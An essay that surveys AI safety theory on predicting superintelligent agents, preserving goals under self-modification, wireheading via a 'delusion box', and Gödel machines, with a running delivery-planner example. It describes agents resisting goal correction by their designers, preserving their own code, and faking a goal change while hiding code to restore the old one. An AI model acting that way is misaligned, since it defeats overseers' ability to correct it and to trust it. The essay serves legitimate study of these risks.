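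In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses a similar case to ask what it means to believe that someone is intelligent. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would guess the same move for either in any position. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he predicts that Kasparov will win.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads.

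The core of Yudkowsky's reply to the event-horizon thesis is that we can predict outcomes without predicting actions. According to LessWrong, if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how. The predictions involved in Friendly AI tend to be of this kind, according to the same page, which refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Knowability of FAI*.

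One of his readers objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Another replied that you can work out where the ball will go from the odds of each bounce, but you can't work out who will win from the odds of each of Kasparov's moves. The RandomBlue example shows why this reply is right.

A third reader thought there was nothing remarkable to explain. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat turns the heating on and off as needed to hold the temperature, so the outcome stays constant while the actions vary. This seems the best explanation, and it makes clear that the prediction fails if somebody resets the thermostat or if the heater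 is too small for a cold January.

### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* retains the sound part of the argument by contradiction, which is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. An agent that builds a more capable successor must therefore approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do.

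An agent can still reason about all its successor's possible actions at once. The old planner might establish that any routes the new planner issues will need at most 400 litres, even though it can't establish that the new planner will send van 7 down Mill Road on Tuesday and that this will be fine. In the mathematical theory of such agents, the successor's particular actions appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every action".

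LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who decided to run the program without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov. They reasoned about how it searched through possible games, which gave them a justified belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. He allows that statistical predictions can beat guesswork, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. He also describes opponents who went further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world came to look like, so anyone who knew the values could predict a great deal.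 The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. They found that some processes have a predictable large-scale pattern even when no shortcut can predict their exact state.

His stronger argument is that any desirable state of the world can be reached by endless paths, most of which are unsafe or have bad side effects. Knowing a system's goal therefore lets us predict only what the goal specifies. A delivery firm may correctly predict that every parcel will arrive by six and still not foresee that all twenty vans will pass a primary school at half past eight.

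Yampolskiy's proof is about predicting specific actions, so it doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. If safety depends on some property that all the permitted actions share, such as legality in chess, someone might prove that an AI's actions will have that property without predicting the actions. But his argument about paths gives a reason to think it will be hard to find a property that is both provable and close to what people mean by safety.

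### Where would knowledge of the goal come from?

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search and the criterion it used to choose moves. In an essay for a competition on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody will have this advantage with the systems most likely to become generally intelligent, so predicting outcomes from known goals begs the question.

They consider what a system's "goal" could be. It might be a summary of how the system behaves, as when we say that rabbits desire carrots and mean that they tend to eat them. In that case, we have to know what the system does before we can say what its goal is. The goal might instead be something the system learned in training, which raises the same doubt as the network trained on photographs of tanks. Their example is a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth, and later paints the floor red because it had learned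 to like the colour. Only a goal that engineers had written in directly would solve the problem, and the essay calls that a technological fantasy for such systems.

The objection is strong against anyone who assumes that a trained system has the goal its trainers intended. It is weaker as a charge of circularity, because inferring a goal from past behaviour and using it to predict future behaviour is ordinary induction, which people also use to predict what rabbits will do. Such induction can fail, so it would help to know how much past behaviour can establish.

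### How far past behaviour narrows the future

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how far an observer can predict an idealised agent's choices from its past behaviour. The observer watches the agent in one environment and records what it saw, what it chose, and how well things turned out on a scale from 0 to 1, but can't look inside it. Something in the environment then changes, and the observer tries to predict what the agent will choose.

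The mathematics relies on four assumptions. The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others and on hidden factors. It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. It is "grounded", which means that the model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the original environment. The observer has data on every decision, so the agent must sometimes have tried each of them.

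*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can generalise to a wide range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy. This lends some support to the idea of a world model, but the proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels. In the original environment, 40 of every 100 patients are at the upper level. All 40 recover under treatment 1, but only 20 recover under treatment 0. Among the other 60, 20 recover under either treatment. The hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug that holds blood pressure at the upper level.

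Treatment 1 isn't necessarily the best choice, even though it cured everyone at that blood pressure level. Hidden factors such as fitness may have affected both blood pressure and recovery, so the 60 patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed might respond differently from the original 40. The record doesn't show how the AI expects those 60 to respond, so for all the observer knows, it expects anywhere from none to all of them to recover. The AI may therefore expect anything from 40 to 100 recoveries in total under treatment 1, and anything from 20 to 80 under treatment 0.

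These ranges overlap, so the observer can't exclude either choice. The paper gives two causal models that fit the original record perfectly. An AI with the first model expects 80 recoveries under treatment 1 and 20 under treatment 0, while an AI with the second expects 40 under treatment 1 and 80 under treatment 0. The two AIs would make opposite decisions in the new hospital, even though they would have looked identical in the original one.

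The first theorem generalises this reasoning. When the outcome is success or failure and the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can exclude a decision *d\** exactly when some other decision *d* satisfies

P(success and *z*, under *d*) > P(success and *z*, under *d\**) + 1 − P(*z*, under *d\**),

where *z* is the condition that the change imposes and all the probabilities come from the original environment. The left side is the worst result the agent could expect from *d*, and the right side is the best it could expect from *d\**. In the hospital, excluding treatment 0 would require 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6, which it isn't.

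The term 1 − P(*z*) is the share of past cases that did not meet the new condition, so prediction is easier when that condition was already common. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients had been at the upper level, and that 80 of those 90 recovered under treatment 1 and 50 under treatment 0. The AI could then expect at least 80 recoveries from treatment 1 and at most 60 from treatment 0, so it would certainly reject treatment 0. In the paper, an agent is weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains.

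The paper also relaxes its assumptions. The AI's beliefs might differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure. Or it might pursue its own idea of health, which agrees with the real measure of health at least 90% of the time when the real measure indicates health. In another variation, the hospital gives no second drug but takes older patients, 90% of whom are at the upper level. In the last variation, the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change.

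| Case | Guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 over 0 | Guaranteed advantage of treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug, exact beliefs | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Second drug, slightly wrong beliefs | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Second drug, the AI's own idea of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unknown change | −1 | −1 |

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the alternative's guaranteed advantage over it is above zero, and none of these values is. A value of −1 means that the record gives no information. When the kind of change is unknown, the value is −1 for every record, however long.

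The observer can narrow the range by using records from several environments, or facts about which variables influence which. But no amount of observed behaviour can settle some questions, such as whether the AI believes that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour can't rule out that the AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense, or establish that they are even close to fair by its own model.

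These results limit what an observer can prove from behaviour alone. They don't mean that a medical AI is likely to choose at random when a hospital changes its drugs. An observer who could inspect the AI's world model, or who had good reason to think simple models more likely, could predict more. Bellot and colleagues take the results as a reason to work on designing and inferring world models.

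### An agent's forecast of its own decision

Even an agent with complete access to its own code can't, in general, foresee its decisions before computing them. Suppose the planner contains a routine that predicts, before the planner chooses, whether it will take the motorway or the back road. A programmer could make the planner read the prediction and do the opposite, and the routine would then always be wrong. Even without this trick, predicting the choice would gain little. If the planner finds the best route by comparing thousands, a reliable prediction requires either the same comparison or an equally good shortcut, which the planner could use in place of the comparison.

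Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this limit in a more ambitious argument that no procedure can certify a very intelligent system as safe. They claim that no intelligent system can be certain in advance how its own deliberation will end. A certification procedure would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run it on itself. The system would then know with certainty how its deliberations about harmful acts would end, which they claim is impossible.

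However, "the result of its deliberation" may mean the exact decision or some property of it. The claim about self-prediction is plausible for exact decisions, but a safety procedure only needs to predict a property. The planner can be certain that any routes it sends to the vans will have passed the 400-litre check before it has worked out which routes to send.

Their essay also concedes that the argument doesn't affect predictions that are highly probable rather than certain. People often make such predictions about themselves, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The essay argues that, with stakes this high, a probabilistic prediction would need a provable margin of error, and that no reliable method yet provides one for such systems. That demand is reasonable, but it falls far short of showing that prediction is impossible.

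### When the system can change itself

A bet on the chess engine is safe because the engine keeps the same goal and the same skill throughout the game. If a faulty rewrite halfway through reversed the sign of the score it uses to judge positions, the engine would try to lose, and the stronger it was, the more reliably it would do so. Greater competence makes outcomes more predictable only for someone who correctly identifies the system's goal.

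Self-modification also makes a good record less useful. If the first planner delivered every parcel by six o'clock for 300 days, that is good evidence about the first planner, but it is evidence about the second only to the extent that the rewrite left the relevant parts unchanged. The theorems of Bellot and colleagues assume a fixed agent in a changing environment, whereas a rewrite may give the agent a different model of the world or a different utility function. Bellot and colleagues show that, for the medical AI, both guaranteed advantages fall to −1 in the extreme case where nothing is known about how the AI's own idea of health relates to the real measure.

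Assuming that a self-improving system will be competent is no safer than assuming what its goal is. *General agents contain world models* notes that an agent can't be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in an environment if nobody can feasibly learn how that environment works. A chess engine plays by the same rules in every game, but a self-improving system may move into areas that neither it nor its designers have a reliable model of.

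Demski therefore argues in *Understanding Trust* that designers must give an AI good properties at the start and also ensure that it will have no motive to remove its safeguards later. The delivery firm can put the rule for scoring routes out of the planner's reach, like the fuel check, because the rule is in a single file. When the goal is spread through a network's trained parameters, designers have no such file to lock, so predicting the outcome depends partly on whether the system would choose to keep its goal.

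## Whether an agent would preserve its own goals

An agent that is able to rewrite its goal may have no reason to do so. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to keep the goal it has. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that appears whatever the AI's design unless somebody counteracts it. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent chooses whichever action best serves its present goal.
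2. Changing its goal is an action, so the agent judges that by its present goal too.
3. After the change it would work towards the new goal, and the old one would normally suffer.
4. So the agent will normally refuse the change.

Suppose the delivery planner's goal is to get parcels to customers on time, and it manages 94 in every 100. Someone offers to rewrite it so that its goal is for vans to leave the depot on time. The rewritten planner could meet that goal perfectly by sending vans out half empty, but only 30 parcels in 100 would then arrive on time. The planner judges the rewrite by its present goal, so it compares 94 with 30 and refuses, even though its successor would score perfectly on the new goal.

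*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, considers a system whose programmers left its goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. The system should expect its later versions to modify themselves too, so it has a reason to write the goal out clearly for them. But to make a vague goal precise, the system must choose among several precise versions, and the original may not determine which is right.

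The third premise includes the word "normally" because Omohundro allowed exceptions. A system whose goal refers to its own stored goal might do best by changing what it stores. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. He thought both cases were unlikely and was more interested in a third, in which a system changes its goal to deter an enemy.

### Three ways to value the future

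Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three natural ways to build the agent. In their model, the agent scores each day between 0 and 1 and discounts later days by a factor γ. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's score is multiplied by 0.9 and the next day's by 0.81, so a constant daily score *s* adds up to *s*/(1 − γ), or 10*s*. The planner's 94% punctuality, a daily score of 0.94, therefore adds up to 9.4.

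The agents differ in how they compute Q, the value of an action:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and the one it will have after the action is uₜ₊₁. V is the value of everything later if the policy in brackets chooses the later actions. That policy is either π, which the agent follows now, or πₜ₊₁, which the action installs. The hedonistic agent scores each later day with the utility function it will have that day, while the other two agents keep using uₜ.

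For the offer to count vans instead of parcels, the three give different answers:

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future utility function | Either policy | 9.4 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Realistic | Present utility function | Future policy | 9.4 | 3 |

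The hedonistic agent accepts. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for this agent to install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. The chess agent that reset its own utility function was hedonistic in this sense. After the change, such an agent might act only to survive and keep collecting its constant score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which to expect.

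The ignorant agent has no preference between keeping its goals and changing them. It assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever changes it makes to itself, so every change looks harmless, including one that wrecks it. A designer can accidentally build an ignorant agent by giving it a model of the world in which its actions affect everything except itself.

Only the realistic agent refuses to install a successor that would act worse by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose a successor would act worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy, and the agent won't install it. Any successor it installs is therefore as good as the original by that standard, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. A successor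 may still contain bad instructions for situations that its own choices will never lead to.

Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties at random. This result is more useful for safety because the ignorant agent also has an optimal policy under which it never modifies itself, but no reason to prefer that policy.

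Some harmless changes are useful, such as a rewrite that finds the same routes in half the time. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty could prevent improvements as well as damage.

The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the action that is best according to its beliefs, and that it knows which actions would modify it and how. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world depend on the modifications themselves. The theorem covers only changes the agent makes to itself, so it doesn't apply when someone else modifies the agent.

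Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", and I agree. An agent that perfectly maximises a utility function, taking every consequence into account, will not choose to stop maximising it. I think the other two agents' failures are more informative, because both agents maximise something perfectly and still lose their goals. This suggests that competence alone won't produce Omohundro's drive to preserve goals.

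### Keeping a goal and cheating on it

A realistic chess agent would never set its utility function to 1, but it might still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. This would leave its utility function intact while feeding it false information.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility together with self-modification. They modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises reward in any environment. They gave each agent a "delusion box" that let it set its own inputs to any value. They also made the agent's code part of the environment, and the environment could read and overwrite that code.

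Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which sought reward, a particular goal, accurate predictions and knowledge. Each agent had access to a box that let it alter its own inputs. The box undermined the first three agents because they could use it to feed themselves high rewards, the appearance of success, and inputs that are trivial to predict, respectively. Only the knowledge-seeking agent was found to behave as expected, because inputs that an agent has written for itself teach it nothing about the world.

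Ring and Orseau's other main result is that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its own code. The box can supply all the reward the agent seeks, so the remaining danger is that the environment might rewrite its code. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent may also end up caring only about survival, but it does so by changing its utility function, while Ring and Orseau's agent keeps its code intact. An agent can therefore preserve its goal without doing the useful work that its designer wanted the reward to represent.

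Omohundro thought designers could avoid this problem by defining utility in terms of what they want to happen in the world, rather than an internal register that counts chess wins. That works only if the agent has a stable way of describing the world.

### When the agent changes its picture of the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens to an agent's goal when the agent changes its ontology, the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal, even though it hasn't decided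 to abandon that goal.

The delivery planner could face a more ordinary version of this problem. In its first model, every parcel is either in the van or with the customer, and its goal counts the parcels with customers. A better model also includes parcels in lockers, with neighbours and on doorsteps. Comparing futures by the present goal doesn't help, because that goal assigns no score to a parcel on a doorstep.

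De Blanc proposed translating the old utility function into the new model, and tried this on a simple example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

The method looks for two maps, one from the new states to the old ones and one back, that make each model, after translation, predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. De Blanc's program started from random maps and repeatedly made small improvements. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, and the middle location corresponded about equally to the two old locations between the ends. The translated goal assigned 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere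 else, which is what most people would expect.

The same map preserves other goals less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the map would assign full value to the new second location and about half value to the new middle one. The original goal gave no location partial value. An agent that could only choose between the middle location and the right end would now prefer the middle, a preference that was not part of its original goal.

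De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It needs a finite list of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and controls stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. It also picks the translation that best preserves the structure of the two models, which may not be the one the designers would want.

The theorem about realistic agents avoids this difficulty because its utility functions score histories of actions and observations, and the possible observations stay the same when the agent adopts a new theory. De Blanc considered this approach and found it unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment, and observations are only a stand-in for it. Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives a good reason to agree with him, since an agent with a goal about observations can cheat by altering what it observes. A goal about the world discourages this but may not survive a change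 of theory.

### Bargains and threats

An agent that knows exactly what its goal means can sometimes still do better by changing it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, collected cases where other agents give it a reason to do so. They argue that a smarter agent may find more reasons to change its goal, so intelligence and goals are not independent in some environments. This would violate Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

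In one of their cases, an AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Suppose her help is worth 10 units of utility to the AI and giving the reward would lose it 3. Once she has helped, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, so Alice expects it to break its promise and doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise would lose it 20, Alice helps, and the AI is 7 better off by its original goal.

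Threats can also give an agent a reason to change its goals. Omohundro was interested in an exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its goal and shows this to its enemies, who then leave it alone. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that criminal systems might agree to add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid imprisonment.

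In these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goal, so the first two premises of the basic argument hold, but the third fails. Miller and colleagues expect most such cases to meet three conditions. The agent must expect the change to lead to better results by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AI far more powerful than everything around it wouldn't meet the second condition, so it would have little reason to bargain away its goal.

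A series of such bargains can do harm even if a single one does not. Miller and colleagues describe one AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and another whose only goal is to make thumbtacks. Suppose the first could make 100 paperclips alone. In an alliance, the two could make 120 of each product, provided that both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. The paperclip AI agrees because its original goal favours the extra 20 paperclips.

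A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then arrives. It threatens to start a war that would leave only 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks unless the allies adopt its goal. If they do, the three of them can make 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared goal, war is worth 40 and surrender is worth 150, so they surrender. The first AI now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it approved both changes by the goal it had at the time.

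Approval by the present goal at every step doesn't imply approval by the original goal at the end, which is a serious gap in the argument that a self-modifying system would preserve its goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI should add a clause at the first change, forbidding any later change that would make it worse off according to an earlier utility function. With that clause, the paperclip AI would have refused to surrender. But the clause may be hard to keep, because an AI that still has its original goal would want its successors to be free to change back toward that goal, and its partners won't trust a preference for thumbtacks that the next change could remove.

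The AI would lose even less by faking the change. Miller and colleagues point out that it could appear to adopt a new goal while hiding a virus that later restores the old one. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that is difficult to fake. So whether an AI would really change its goal under pressure depends largely on how well others can inspect it, and people may not be able to inspect a trained network well enough.

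### Small errors in choosing a successor

Real agents also make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but dropped the assumption that the agent always finds the best action. Their agent is an ε-optimiser, meaning its choice falls short of the best available by at most ε in total discounted value.

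If ε is small, one might expect the eventual damage to be small too. But the agent makes its choice today, when distant days count for very little. A loss of δ that begins on day *t* is worth only γᵗ⁻¹δ today, and today's choice can't lose more than ε. So δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the most that anyone could lose, which is 1/(1 − γ):

loss on day *t* ≤ min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9, the planner can lose at most 10. With ε = 0.01, a thousandth of that maximum, the permitted loss is 0.01 on day 1, about 0.1 on day 23 and about 1 on day 45. By day 67 it reaches the maximum of 10.

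A planner could reach this bound. Suppose it installs a series of successors that deliver perfectly for 66 days and then leave every van in the depot for ever. Viewed from day 1, the total loss is slightly less than 0.01, so an ε-optimiser may choose this plan. A planner that couldn't modify itself would still have to come within 0.01 of the best choice on day 67, and leaving the vans in the depot would fall far short of that. If the planner can replace itself, the margin applies only to its choice of successor, not to the successor's later choices.

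Other faults don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues examined agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 a day, the loss never exceeds 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however many times the agent modifies itself. If its beliefs are wrong by at most 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Such an agent always chooses what is best by its nearly correct standard, so it never installs a successor that is worse by that standard.

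This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate so far. In their model, people can't correct the agent, and it can modify itself in any way at any time. The result also depends on discounting. If the firm really cared so little about day 67, it would have lost almost nothing by its own standard. But designers often discount because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and they still care what happens then. For them, an agent that chooses better but has a slightly wrong goal may be safer over a long period than a slightly careless agent with the right goal.

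### When the first goal is wrong

So far, losing the goal has counted as the failure. But suppose the firm wants to change the goal. The planner counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans it, and 94 in 100 scans are on time. The firm finds that drivers have been throwing parcels over fences to keep the planner's figures up, so it wants the planner to count parcels that reach the customer's hands. Drivers would then have to wait at doors, and only 80 in 100 scans would be on time.

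A realistic planner compares 94 with 80 and refuses the change, just as it refused the goal of sending vans out half empty. It makes the same calculation whether a change would correct its goal or corrupt it. It has a reason to resist the firm's change if it can, and Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents. The better an agent is at preserving its goal, the more important it is that the designers get that goal right the first time.

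Letting the agent learn its goal doesn't automatically help. If learning replaces one utility function with another, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because further learning would change its current goal. It may also stop exploring if trying unfamiliar actions lowers its expected score, and so keep a mistaken model of the world.

The correctable goal system that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 suggests a way round this, since a complaint about fences would change the planner's beliefs about what the firm wants without changing its utility function. But the firm would still have to specify what counts as evidence of what it wants, and a planner with the wrong rule for interpreting that evidence would preserve that rule.

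## Changing code only after a proof

The slightly careless agent that Tětek and colleagues studied could ruin itself because it installed successors based on slightly wrong judgements. A stricter agent would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such an agent in *Gödel Machines*. He named it after Kurt Gödel because the machine reasons about its own program, much as Gödel built formulas that refer to themselves.

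### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The first, a problem solver, deals with the outside world. It need not be very good, so the delivery firm could use its existing planner. The second, a proof searcher, looks for rewrites of the machine's code together with proofs that they are worth making.

That requires an exact definition of worth. Schmidhuber's standard choice is

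u(*s*, Env) = E_μ[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, Env].

Here *s* is the machine's whole internal state, including its program, and Env is the state of its environment. The machine receives a reward *r* at every time step, *t* is the present step and *T* is the last step of its life. E_μ is the expected value under μ, the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. The machine may not know μ exactly. The utility is therefore the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. If the planner earns a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered on time, expects to deliver 94 on time each day and has 100 days left, its utility is 9,400. Designers can substitute any other utility function they can write formally, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

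The proof searcher also needs axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. Some describe the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory. Others define which inputs count as reward, what resources computation uses, and what the utility function is. The axioms about the environment can describe it completely or assume very little, perhaps only that some computable probability distribution produces the inputs. Other axioms describe the machine's initial state, including the text of its own program. The program can contain axioms that describe the program itself, using the same technique that lets a program print its own text.

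The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, each of which writes one proof, rather than writing out every possible proof in order of length. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just read from its own memory, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls the *switchprog*.

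The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(state at *t*₁ with the switch on) > u(state at *t*₁ with the switch off).

The switch is a single bit in memory that starts at 0. The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the change both take time. When a proof ends with a line of this form, a checking routine makes sure that *t*₁ has not passed, sets the switch to 1, waits until *t*₁ and hands control to the *switchprog*. No other instruction can do this. The *switchprog* may then replace anything except a few hardware items, such as the clock and the incoming data. It may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms or even the utility function.

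### What the optimality theorem compares

If the switch stays off, the machine keeps running its present program, which continues to search for better rewrites and carries out any that it proves useful. To satisfy the target theorem, a rewrite must therefore be better than anything the machine might do by waiting.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states this formally. It applies to any utility function that can be written in the machine's formal language, provided the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. If the machine has proved the target theorem for a rewrite, then starting that rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

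Suppose the planner delivers 90 parcels a day and has 100 days left. A proposed rewrite would deliver 94 a day but would delete the proof searcher to save memory. If the present program were kept, it would find a rewrite after ten days that delivers 98 a day. Rejecting the proposed rewrite would therefore result in 10 × 90 + 90 × 98 = 9,720 deliveries, while accepting it would result in 100 × 94 = 9,400. The target theorem is false, so a sound proof system will never prove it.

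A second version of the rewrite also delivers 94 parcels a day but keeps the searcher. It reaches the same improvement after ten days, so it delivers 10 × 94 + 90 × 98 = 9,760 parcels in total, and the target theorem is true. The machine can prove the theorem without calculating any totals, by showing that the rewrite adds four parcels a day until then and leaves the search unchanged.

People often ask Schmidhuber what stops the second or third change from being destructive, and the same reasoning provides an answer. The machine evaluates the first rewrite by everything it leads to, including later rewrites, so a change that led to disaster would score badly. One proof covers the change, the changes that follow it, and any changes to how the machine makes changes. But the Löbian obstacle arises here, because such a proof has to establish something about rewrites that the new program will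 accept based on its own proofs.

The term "globally optimal" overstates this result. The theorem only compares making a rewrite with waiting, so it doesn't establish that the new program is the best possible, or even good. A different proof searcher might have found a better program first.

Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough, because consistent axioms can be false. For example, an axiom stating that vans burn no extra fuel in a headwind leads to no contradiction, but it could let the machine prove that a worse planner is better. A proof ensures that a rewrite will actually raise expected utility only if the axioms are true of the hardware and the world.

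### A wrong reward and a slow search

A machine with true axioms can still have a bad utility function. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can replace this function only after proving that the change is better according to the current function. Like the realistic planner that counted scanned parcels, it would therefore reject a correction as readily as a bogus function that would make rewards easy to get.

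He also mentions that in some environments a machine gets the most reward by becoming stupid. If reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Ring and Orseau's delusion box creates such an environment.

The theorem does not keep the fleet within 400 litres either. It concerns expected utility, so a rewrite that delivers more parcels on average but occasionally breaks the fuel limit can pass. The firm could also require the machine to prove, before each rewrite, that neither the new program nor any program it leads to will ever issue routes above the limit.

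Finding the proofs is the practical difficulty. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that shrinks quickly as the technique gets longer. If the language has ten instructions and the first useful technique is twenty instructions long, that technique gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If the technique then takes 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

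Schmidhuber proves that this searcher is optimal in one sense: however hard the task becomes, it is slower than the best technique only by a constant factor. In the example the constant is 10²⁰. The machine could reduce it by proving that a faster searcher is worth installing, but it would have to find that first proof with the slow searcher. He ends the paper by asking which theorems designers should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to discover them. Undecidability also means that some real improvements have no proof.

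Schmidhuber responds to this last limit by saying that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That underrates testing. A firm that runs a new planner for a month and sees deliveries rise from 94 to 97 has good grounds for keeping it, even without a proof. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning systems also relied on testing. They modified themselves freely, and a procedure called the success-story algorithm later undid any change that had not led to faster reward. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proof with tests. Proof has a clear advantage over testing where a bad change can't be undone.

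Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one subroutine and takes only a moment to install, the machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile even if the value of every outcome is unknown.

### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

Programmers have built a system that changes in roughly this way. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, describes Milawa, a program that helps people find mathematical proofs and then checks them. It checks them with a proof checker, a function that tests whether each step in a proof follows the rules.

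Milawa's original checker is short enough for people to read and trust, but it accepts only the smallest steps, so proofs of anything interesting become enormous. Deriving "B or A" from "A or B", for instance, takes two further lines.

Milawa therefore has a command called *switch*, which replaces the checker with one that the user has written. Before the program obeys, the user must prove a statement called the fidelity claim, and the checker now in use must accept the proof. In outline, the claim is:

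for every *x*, if the new checker accepts *x* as a proof of a formula, then some *p* exists that the original checker accepts as a proof of the same formula.

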